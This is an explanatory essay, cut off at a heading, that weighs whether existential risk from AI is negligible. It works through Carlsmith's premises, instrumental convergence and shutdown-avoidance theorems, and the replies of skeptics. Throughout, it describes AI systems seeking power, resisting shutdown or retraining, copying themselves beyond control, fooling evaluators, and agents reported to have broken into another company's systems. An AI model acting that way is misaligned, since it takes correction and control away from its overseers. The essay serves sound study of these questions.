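# Is the risk from advanced AI negligible? What skeptics have and have not argued

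## What it means to call the risk from advanced AI negligible

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems cause human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science guided by more than 100 experts, found that some experts consider outcomes as extreme as extinction plausible, while others consider them implausible. Skeptics hold that the risk is negligible, minor or not shown to be serious. Those who hold that it is serious, whatever probability they give it, are called "the concerned" here.

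### The terms

The usual definition of existential risk, from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is a threat that intelligent life from Earth will go extinct prematurely or that its potential will be permanently and drastically destroyed (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, *Extinction of the human species*, 2025). The 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population but was not an existential catastrophe, because humanity recovered. The impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid, like the one that struck the Earth 66 million years ago, could be one, and so could a world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, even if it killed no one.

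Superintelligence means an AI system that far outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. A system would qualify if it did better physics than the best physicists, wrote better software than the best engineers and planned better than the best generals. A program that only plays chess does not qualify, even if it beats the world champion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a lower bar, which a system meets if it equals or surpasses people on all or almost all cognitive tasks.

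Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. It can fail in simple ways. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. In another experiment, feedback from people made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. "Goal" here means what a system's behaviour tends to bring about, whether or not the system wants or feels anything.

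Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace AI systems that act against their interests. Bengio and colleagues apply the term only when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. A dramatic example would be a system that copies itself to computers beyond its developer's reach faster than anyone can delete the copies. A less dramatic one would be a world in which governments and companies had handed so many decisions to AI systems that nobody could take them back. The definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) covers both.

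Humanity could permanently lose control of AI without going extinct. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) says in a footnote that the outcomes would vary in severity, and that many would be bad futures in which people survive. Those futures could still count as existential catastrophes if they were bad enough and inescapable.

Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system as their tool. A fraudster might use one to imitate a relative's voice, or a terrorist group might use one to help design a pathogen. Misuse and loss of control overlap when someone deliberately instructs a system to escape oversight. The distinction still matters, because a person can be confident that AI systems will never escape human control and still worry about who controls them.

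### From Turing to the 2023 statement

The worry is about as old as the computer. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme, Alan Turing (1951) assumed for the sake of argument that intelligent machines were possible and asked what would follow. He reasoned that the machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another, and he expected them to take control at some stage.

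In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed every human intellect could design a better machine, because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, and that the better machine could then design a better one again. He called this process an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Skeptics and people worried about advanced AI still argue over that condition.

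For decades few people treated the risk from advanced AI as urgent. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the argument that a superintelligence could outmanoeuvre people wherever its goals conflicted with theirs, and that it might hide the conflict until they could no longer stop it. By 2015 several well-known scientists and technologists had voiced similar fears.

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a "global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders of Meta had not signed. The statement was deliberately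 short. According to a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might open up discussion.

Because the statement was so brief, its signatories did not commit to a probability, a date or an account of how extinction would come about. Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both honestly sign it. The list of names is therefore evidence that many prominent people took the risk seriously, but poor evidence of how large they thought it was.

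The dispute made front-page news again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned with a warning that superhuman systems were close and that the people building them believed these systems could kill everyone. Two months earlier, OpenAI had acknowledged that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, so there was already a concrete example to consider in the debate about control.

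### Five claims under one word

A person who calls the risk negligible may be making any of these claims:

1. Superintelligence is impossible, or so far off that it has no bearing on the coming decades.
2. Superintelligence may well arrive, and people would be able to control it.
3. Nobody has proved that there is a danger.
4. Other problems deserve the attention, including the harm that AI does today.
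5. Nobody can know the probability.

Only the claims about arrival and about control are reasons to think the probability is low. Bengio and colleagues report that experts who find catastrophe implausible give matching grounds, either that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will identify and prevent dangerous behaviour. In their analysis, a loss of control can happen only if the systems are capable enough to undermine human control, have a propensity to use their capabilities that way, and are deployed where they have the access and opportunity to do so. Skeptics who doubt that superintelligence will arrive deny the first condition, and those who expect control to hold deny the second or third.

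The claim that superintelligence is far off is weaker than the claim that it is impossible. It lowers the probability of a catastrophe by a given date but has no bearing on what happens after that. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2150 can consistently call the risk this century negligible and the risk over three centuries large.

The danger is unproven, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that there is insufficient evidence to determine reliably whether and how today's capabilities and propensities would scale up to a loss of control. But an unproven claim can have a probability of 1% or of 40%. Missing evidence lowers a probability only when a search would have been likely to find that evidence, and nobody can test systems that do not exist yet. Tests on present systems are a partial substitute, but how far their results apply to future systems is disputed.

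The claim about attention concerns priorities. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins report the objection that a focus on human extinction may draw attention away from catastrophes that people, especially marginalised and indigenous peoples, are living through now. A critic can hold this view and also think that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 5%. The critic may believe that little can be done about it, or that the same effort does more good elsewhere. These arguments deserve an answer as arguments about what to do, but they are not evidence about how likely the catastrophe is.

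The claim that nobody can know the probability has good support. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give three obstacles to robust estimates of extinction risk: some events are so rare that there is little evidence about them, some developments are entirely unprecedented, so researchers must rely on expert judgement, and some dangers interact in ways too complex to calculate. Superintelligence is a clear example of an unprecedented development. But if the probability is unknowable, calling it tiny is no more justified than calling it large.

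In practice, people mix the five claims together. A skeptic may open an interview by saying that today's chatbots make silly mistakes (a claim about capability) and close it by saying that regulators should look at fraud instead (a claim about priorities). Both claims may be right, but the second is not evidence that the risk has a low probability.

### Putting numbers on "negligible"

Whether a probability is large or small depends on what it is compared with. For human extinction, one standard is the risk from natural causes, including asteroids, supervolcanoes and any that nobody has thought of. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, worked out how high that risk could be.

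They estimated the risk from how long humanity has lasted, because a list of individual hazards might leave something out. If extinction strikes at a constant yearly rate μ, the chance that a species survives for t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years, which would be very unlikely if the rate were high. If the chance of surviving that long is set at one in ten, μ is about 1 in 87,000 a year, and they have "modest confidence" that the true rate is lower. If the chance is set at one in a million, μ is about 1 in 14,000 a year, a ceiling they regard as nearly certain. The one-in-ten calculation gives 1 in 870,000 a year if it uses the two million years that the whole genus *Homo* has existed.

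Over a century, these yearly ceilings come to about 0.11%, 0.7% and 0.011%. The table lists them alongside three possible views of the risk from AI.

| Chance of catastrophe from AI over a century | As a constant yearly chance | Against the near-certain natural ceiling (0.7%) | Against the likely ceiling (0.11%) | Against the ceiling from the genus *Homo* (0.011%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 950 | 14 times | 87 times | 870 times |
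| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.4 times | 9 times | 87 times |
| 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | a seventh | slightly below | 9 times |

Toby Ord, who co-wrote the paper on the natural bound, holds the view in the top row. He has elsewhere put the chance of extinction from unaligned AI in the coming century at about one in ten, which would make AI far more dangerous than nature. Even 1% is above every ceiling in the table. The risk from AI drops to the likely natural maximum only at about 0.1%, and the true natural risk may be much smaller, since the ceilings are upper limits. Fossil estimates for mammals, used in the paper as a cross-check, run up to 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 0.02% a century for a typical species.

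One objection to the natural bound is survivorship bias. Only a species that has survived can count its years, so a long record might reflect luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this objection with several models of how long a species takes to become capable of studying its own past. If that step happens by chance at a constant rate, correcting for survivorship less than doubles the ceilings, however slow the step is on average. The bound fails if the step takes a fixed period of nearly 200,000 years and cannot happen early, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find this implausible. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, citing the risk researcher Seth Baum, also caution that modern civilisation has weaknesses that early humans did not, so a hazard that humans survived in the past could do more damage today.

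Humanity's long record of survival offers no reassurance about AI either, because our ancestors never faced it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues make this point about all human-made dangers, and they name AGI among the future technologies that nobody should dismiss too quickly. Their example is nuclear war. President Kennedy put the odds of one during the Cuban Missile Crisis at between one in three and even. If only one in a thousand nuclear wars ended in human extinction, the extinction risk that year would have been more than four times the near-certain upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes.

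The comparison is also slightly mismatched, because the natural bound covers extinction, while existential risk from AI includes permanent disempowerment as well. Extinction is hard to bring about because, as ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins point out, a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, in every environment that people inhabit. A skeptic can fairly use this to argue that extinction is unlikely, but it is a weaker argument against a future in which people survive without power.

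Whether a 0.1% risk is negligible depends on what is at stake. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Societies do act on smaller probabilities, including some that most people would readily call negligible. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, though Ord estimates the chance that one will hit the Earth in the coming century at 1 in 120,000. When people feared that a particle collider in the United States might destroy the planet, physicists produced estimates of the risk that ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 50 million.

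Putting the risk from AI that low takes a good deal of confidence. Suppose a skeptic thinks superintelligence has a one-in-ten chance of arriving this century and a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe if it does. Both are skeptical figures, yet together they give a risk of 1%, not counting misuse of weaker systems. To reach 0.1%, the skeptic must lower one of the two to one in a hundred, which means being nearly certain either that superintelligence will not arrive this century or that it would not cause such a catastrophe if it did.

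## The argument that the risk is serious, and the objections to its steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which Joseph Carlsmith wrote while working for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, splits the path to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability. Having the full argument written out helps show where a skeptic must disagree. Critics also work with this version. The philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks the argument fails, calls it a leading formulation in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) and directs his objections at it.

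### Six premises and their product

Carlsmith's argument is about AI systems that are advanced, planning and strategically aware, which he calls APS systems. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans to achieve objectives. And their picture of the world is accurate enough to include what they could do with more power over people. An APS system need not be a superintelligence, because it has to excel at only some of these tasks.

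He then argues that by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. There will be strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that do not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that do, but that look attractive enough to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion.
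5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
6. That disempowerment will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so their product is the probability that all six premises are true: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product | Futures in which the chain breaks here |
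|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 35% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 13% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 31% |
| Power-seeking does $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 7% |
| It disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% | 8% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

The last column, calculated from his figures, divides up the 95% of futures that avoid catastrophe. In about two thirds of all futures, either APS systems do not arrive in time or safe ones are not much harder to build than unsafe ones. Carlsmith thinks that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would reveal many problems before release. A system could fool the testers only if it had a particular pattern of incentives and nobody caught it. He also expects smaller accidents to serve as warnings,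 and notes that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, would still fall far short of ending human power.

He is pessimistic mainly because of competition. Developers differ in how careful they are, and if the careless ones profit from risky systems, the others will feel pressure to follow. Warnings may not be enough. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but the climate problem is still unsolved.

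Carlsmith asks readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Moderate changes to his original figures can produce a similar increase. Raising both of the 40% figures to 60% more than doubles the product, to about 12%. Treating it as certain that companies will be able to build APS systems by 2070, and will want to, gives about 10% with his original figures for the other four premises.

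Carlsmith's argument does not assume an intelligence explosion. Other versions do, including the one reconstructed in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). Carlsmith thinks rapid progress would make things worse, because people would have less time to correct mistakes, but he finds the risk substantial even if progress is gradual. Showing that no explosion is coming would therefore not be enough to rebut his argument.

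### Whether a long chain pushes the answer down

Multiplying many probabilities easily produces a small number. Someone who gives each premise one chance in three ends up at 11% with two premises and 0.14% with six. The second figure is close to a level that many would call negligible, even though the person was not confident about any of the premises. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on the danger, calls this kind of mistake the "multiple stage fallacy".

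The multiplication is valid, so the mistake has to be in the probabilities being multiplied. Carlsmith describes several ways to get them wrong. One is that people struggle to imagine that the earlier premises have come true. By the time his argument reaches total disempowerment, companies have released power-seeking systems, the systems have done a trillion dollars of damage, and earlier warnings have failed to prevent it. Anyone who estimates the probability of the next step with today's world in mind will probably put it too low. People are also reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise lowers the product.

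The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false. For example, somebody might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives to do so. Carlsmith therefore regards the product of his probabilities as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

He replies that a short argument can hide its steps. If a catastrophe requires six things to happen, stating it as a single claim does not make it more likely. He also recast the argument with three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build (35%), and unsafe ones bring about a catastrophe (20%). The product was again about 5%. He got a matching answer when he reversed the six premises and estimated the chances that things go well. But he already had 5% in mind when he ran these checks, and he concedes that they do little to remove the bias. People who had never seen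 the original six premises would be better test subjects.

The complaint applies to both sides. Skeptics cannot make a danger negligible by describing it in more steps, and the danger still depends on any step that concerned people leave out. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) take the danger seriously but insist that evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. They also note that blocking one path to catastrophe leaves open whether there are others.

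### How different goals could lead to the same behaviour

The usual explanation for why an AI system would seek power is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals give an agent the same useful subgoals. Bostrom's list includes staying in operation, keeping present goals, becoming more capable, developing technology and acquiring resources. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's short version, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead", meaning that even a robot that only has to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off.

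In Carlsmith's version, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. In some circumstances, a system pursues an objective that its designers did not intend.
2. It compares possible plans by how well they would achieve that objective.
3. Its picture of the world is good enough to predict that money, computing power or more time in operation would help.
4. Plans that include getting or keeping these things therefore tend to come out ahead, unless the objective itself counts against them.
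5. People who might shut the system down or retrain it are an obstacle to such plans, so plans that get around those people tend to come out ahead as well.

The argument does not require an AI to be hostile or to love power for its own sake, and it does not apply to every faulty system. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of two towns. The AI might do a lot of harm, but it is not trying to take over more computers or lock the engineers out.

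He accepts that a system with a bad objective might never consider plans that involve seeking power, and that training might produce such systems. He suspects that producing them would be difficult, because they would be able to see that those plans work, but he treats this as an empirical question. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) breaks his premises into narrower claims that are easier to investigate, including claims about whether AI systems will be aware of being in training or deployment, and whether capable, misaligned ones will seek power.

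Carlsmith gives a simple example of the pattern from an OpenAI experiment. Researchers trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. Hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight and seekers for spotting them, but neither team earned any for handling objects. Both teams still learned to take control of the blocks and ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could use them. However, the simulated world was very simple, and Carlsmith notes that the researchers seem to have designed it to find out whether such behaviour would appear.

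People are a possible counterexample, since most intelligent people do not try to rule the world. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that no law makes intelligent agents turn into "ruthless conquistadors". Carlsmith replies that people's restraint depends a lot on their circumstances. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, because the effort is huge and success unlikely, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. He concludes that people do seek power when it is easy enough to get, though he grants that many also hold back for ethical reasons.

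In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to turn the intuition into a theorem. Thorstad explains a simplified version of their model. An agent moves between states and collects a reward in each one, and it discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1. The power of a state s is

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward for being in s now, and E is the average over all the possible reward functions. The fraction in front keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1. A state has a lot of power in this sense if it is a good place to start from whatever the goal turns out to be.

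A small example shows how the proof works. Suppose an agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with two states and move freely between them. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three states. In four of them, the best state is in the room, so a patient agent will prefer the room.

Turner and colleagues proved this in general. If one choice opens up all the options that another does and more, possibly under different labels, then at least as many arrangements of the rewards favour the first choice as favour the second. Shutdown leaves the agent in a single state forever, so most arrangements favour avoiding it.

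### Useful things that an agent might not pursue

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow separates two easily confused claims: that resources would be useful to a superintelligence if it had them, and that it would be rational for the superintelligence to pursue them. A billion dollars would be useful to almost anybody, yet few people try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes years and would probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology first, because doing so would delay the delivery.

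Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, to find out how much convergence remains once the claims are separated. Sia always chooses the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Random desires are equally likely to favour either of two acts.

With three or more acts, however, Sia is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. Under Gallow's assumptions, the spread of Sia's possible expected utilities for an act is proportional to √ΣP(W)², where P(W) is the probability that the act leads to outcome W. This quantity is 1 for an act with a certain outcome and 0.5 for an act with four equally likely outcomes. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be the best option, and also more likely to be the worst. The effect can be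 small. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia's chances of choosing each act are 38%, 33% and 29%.

He also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards acts that leave more choices for later, but none towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. He concludes that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that the "default outcome" of creating a superintelligence is existential catastrophe.

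Other philosophers would concede even less than Gallow, who accepts only goal preservation from Bostrom's list. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin (2024) argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that the whole line of reasoning needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and that neither of two existing kinds of account supports the frightening conclusion.

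Gallow makes a good case against the word "default", but his results do little to show that the risk is negligible. He also proves that if Sia has n acts to choose from, the probability of each one is at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25% with three acts and about 0.1% with eleven. If one of those acts is to disempower humanity, random desires may well make it unlikely without making it negligible. This minimum does not show that the risk is high either, because it shrinks quickly as the number of acts grows, and real agents have a great many options. Developers also do not pick desires at random. As Gallow says, an AI trained for a task may be more likely to want to do that task than to want any of countless other things.

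Thorstad argues that Carlsmith needs more than the claim that AI agents would pursue power. The agents would have to pursue enough power to permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which can seek power without obliterating all their competitors.

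Misalignment can also be trivial, as in Thorstad's example of an AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea. To cause a catastrophe, an AI would have to place far too little value on avoiding human disempowerment, or so much value on something else that it would accept disempowerment to get it.

He doubts that Turner's theorem fills the gap, as he did in an earlier paper. (Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, also starts from the difference between what would help an agent and what it would do.) The theorem is about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that AI agents would also gather resources at everyone else's expense. If an agent is already trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown helps explain why people cannot stop it, but not why it would try.

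Thorstad also asks what would happen if engineers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, with no exit. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most arrangements of the rewards favour going there. If that predicts AI agents' behaviour well, engineers have an easy way to make them harmless. If it doesn't, because a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then counting arrangements was not a good way to predict resistance to shutdown either. An agent also acts on the values it has, so one that values being switched off above everything else will switch itself off, however many rearrangements of its values would have made it do otherwise.

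These are strong objections to using the theorem as a forecast. They are weaker against Carlsmith's argument, which does not assume random goals and requires some deployed systems to be dangerous, not most possible agents. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has other values, and people worried about AI risk doubt that developers can reliably give such values to an AI. Whether training does so is a separate question, and many skeptics' case depends on it.

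In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) takes a position between the two camps. He finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it may not be much use for prediction, because we can't always tell which of an agent's options brings more power without knowing what the agent wants. He thinks convergence is a better guide to the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If he is right, the argument is of little use for predicting how weak systems will behave, but more useful for the powerful systems that people concerned about AI risk have in mind.

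The objections should lower some of Carlsmith's probabilities, particularly for the claims that safe systems are much harder to build and that some deployed systems will seek power on a large scale. If the objections justify halving both, his overall estimate falls to about 1.3%.

### Whether a superintelligence could have a foolish goal

Bostrom's argument also relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A superintelligence's only final goal might be to make paperclips. Swoboda and colleagues list a 2022 paper by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon among the few academic works that argue systematically against the case for existential risk. Müller and Cannon object that the word "intelligence" changes meaning partway through the argument.

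Müller and Cannon say that two claims about superintelligence use different meanings of "intelligence." The prediction that a superintelligence would escape human control refers to general intelligence, which is the full range of human abilities taken further, including the ability to think about one's own goals and ask whether they are worth pursuing. The claim that intelligence is compatible with any goal refers to instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given end. A generally intelligent system could notice that making endless paperclips is pointless, while a merely instrumental one might never become powerful enough to take over. Müller and Cannon conclude that the two claims can't be combined into a sound argument, although they accept that badly designed or badly used instrumental AI could do very serious damage.

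Carlsmith's argument largely avoids the problem, because he defines APS systems by what they can do. They have to plan well, understand what power is useful for, and beat the best humans at some important tasks. Whether they can also reflect on their goals matters only if reflection would improve those goals, which he doubts. A program built to try to lose at chess, for example, would only get better at losing as it became more intelligent. It would not conclude that it ought to win, even if it learned what people mean by "ought".

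Müller and Cannon could fairly respond that a chess program does not reflect on anything. Their objection would succeed if any system able to defeat humanity would also realize that it should not. Human history gives reason to doubt this, since, as Carlsmith notes, intelligent and strategic people have committed many atrocities.

### Grace's list of gaps, and Soares's answer

Katja Grace, who does not dismiss the risk, raises the most wide-ranging set of objections. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she reduces the case to three steps: superhuman AI systems will be goal-directed, their goals will be about as bad for humanity as an empty universe, and they will be able to take control of the future. She then looks for gaps in each step.

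She argues that a system can reliably bring something about without seizing every opportunity to do so. She imagines a household robot made up of a huge number of simple rules, such as one to raise its hands if it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs. It might keep a house tidy for years without looking for new ways to tidy, let alone acquiring resources to do so. Customers might prefer such machines, just as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways.

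One step in the argument is that AI systems' goals would be bad. Grace observes that people disagree about values too, so some distance from any one person's values must be tolerable. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile. If a single component were left out, such as the dislike of boredom, the ideal future by the remaining values might be one pleasant moment repeated forever. Grace replies that faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong. But AI systems that have learned from many pictures of faces hardly ever leave out the nose.

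She adds that many AI systems might have only short-term goals. For example, someone who cares only about winning their current timed chess game should not spend the time gathering resources.

She also doubts that greater intelligence would give AI enough power to defeat humanity. People are powerful mostly because they share and accumulate discoveries. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water that an average person today gets from a tap. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century. People with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. AI agents would also face opponents with powerful AI tools, and people would have good reason not to trust the agents with important jobs. Grace acknowledges that AI systems could be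 better than people at absorbing information and coordinating, which would weaken this objection.

Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, welcomed the list and replied briefly on Twitter. He answered the objection about goal-directedness by writing that narrow systems which do not optimise can exist "but won't matter". He answered the one about values by saying that if you ask an AI for the most facelike image possible, the result does not look very human. He addressed power by citing ribosomes, the tiny structures that build proteins inside cells, as evidence that we lack immense powers only because we don't understand enough. Grace had also objected that the argument, if it worked, would prove too much, because it would apply to corporations as well. Soares replied that people cannot combine into a superintelligent corporation, and that if they could, the corporation would also need the right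 values.

Answers this brief mostly just register disagreement, but the one about faces led to a useful exchange. One commenter pointed out that the most typical face from an image generator looks normal. Others replied that this was the wrong test, because a planner picks the highest-scoring option, which may be very strange. Another commenter denied that agents choose this way, arguing that someone looking for a partner, for example, isn't searching for whatever would most strongly trigger their idea of a good relationship. How reassuring Grace's comparison with faces is depends on whether advanced AI would search for the highest-scoring option.

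Another commenter filled in a step that Soares had left out. Even if most AI systems are harmless, the chance that somebody builds one with a drive to control everything grows with the number of groups building AI. The harmless systems would then have to be capable enough to stop it. This is a reasonable answer to Grace's point about the household robot, but the argument then depends on whether the defending systems would have the advantage.

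Grace concluded that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, because enough of the uncertainties might turn out to be dangerous. But she could not see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely.

### The claim that everyone would die

Yudkowsky wrote in 2023, in a passage that Gallow quotes, that if anyone builds a superhumanly smart AI in anything like current circumstances, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He and Soares made this case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

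They argue that developers train AI systems rather than write them line by line, so the systems end up with goals that nobody chose. They mainly compare this to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes and produced people who use contraception. In their view, a superintelligence with unintended goals would have no reason to keep people alive and would win any conflict with them. Failure would be fatal, they argue, so there would be no second attempt. They call for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

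Some of the sharpest critics of Yudkowsky and Soares share their concern about AI. In a review, the philosopher William MacAskill called their evolution analogy weak and said that they had assumed a sudden leap in AI capabilities. He also said that they confused misalignment with catastrophic misalignment, which is close to Thorstad's point about green tea. Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk* magazine focused on the assumed leap. If progress is gradual, people can learn from the failures of weaker systems, and she did not think the book had done enough to show that progress would be sudden. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that even gradual progress must at some point produce the first system able to defeat humanity, and that experience with weaker systems may not show how it will behave. This is a good reason to worry about the first such system, but not enough to make it nearly certain that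 the system will kill everyone.

The two versions of the argument commit their holders to very different things. Someone who is 95% sure that building APS systems would end in catastrophe must assign an average probability of about 99% to each of Carlsmith's last four premises. A critic who shows that any one of them is no more than 50% likely lowers the probability of catastrophe to 50% or less. The gaps Grace identifies may well be enough to do this, and so may the objections from Gallow and Thorstad.

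Carlsmith's original figures for the same four premises give about 10%. Someone defending a figure near 10% only has to show that the steps are reasonably likely, and can admit that at least one will probably fail. To bring the 10% down to 0.1%, a critic could give about 9% to the claim that safe systems are much harder to build, 14% to a trillion dollars of damage and 9% to the disempowerment of nearly everyone. A skeptic may have good reasons for figures that low, but the failure of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument would not be one of them, since Carlsmith never relied on it.

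## Skeptics who doubt that superintelligence is coming

Carlsmith's argument starts with the arrival of very capable systems, so a skeptic who could refute that step would not need to argue about goals, power or control. Pinker tries to refute it by denying that intelligence is a single quantity that anyone can extrapolate. Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus say the industry is scaling up the wrong kind of system, and Thorstad argues that self-improving machines would run into diminishing returns.

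### Pinker's objection to a single scale

Pinker, who teaches psychology at Harvard, expressed his skepticism in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). On 20 September 2026 Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, challenged him on X to defend it in a public debate. Pinker declined six days later. In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) called debates before an audience "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", but stood by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous. He also gave his reasons, beginning with the nature of intelligence.

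Pinker argues that people who fear superintelligence treat intelligence as an amount of power. In his view, they rank animals, dull humans, smart humans and AI on a single scale, then extend it to a superintelligence that knows everything. He replies that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at solving some problems and bad at others, and that its knowledge of the world has to come from observation and experiment.

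Drug testing illustrates the part about knowledge. However clever a system is, it can't work out by thought alone whether a new drug will damage people's livers. Somebody has to give the drug to animals and then to patients, and wait for the results.

*Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, an essay from Notes from the Circus, questions whether intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has written that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, and extrapolated the trend to AGI by 2027. Both men assume that equal steps on the scale are equal amounts of intelligence. But school grades are stages that human children pass through, and nobody has shown that they mark distances along one dimension.

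In an email exchange with Pinker, the writer Richard Hanania suggested why people may have come to think of intelligence as something real that can be measured on a single scale across species and machines. Psychologists have good evidence for a general factor, known as *g*, behind people's scores on different mental tests, and many of the objections to it are poor. People who saw those objections fail may have gone on to accept the much bigger claim about species and machines.

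### Alexander's reply

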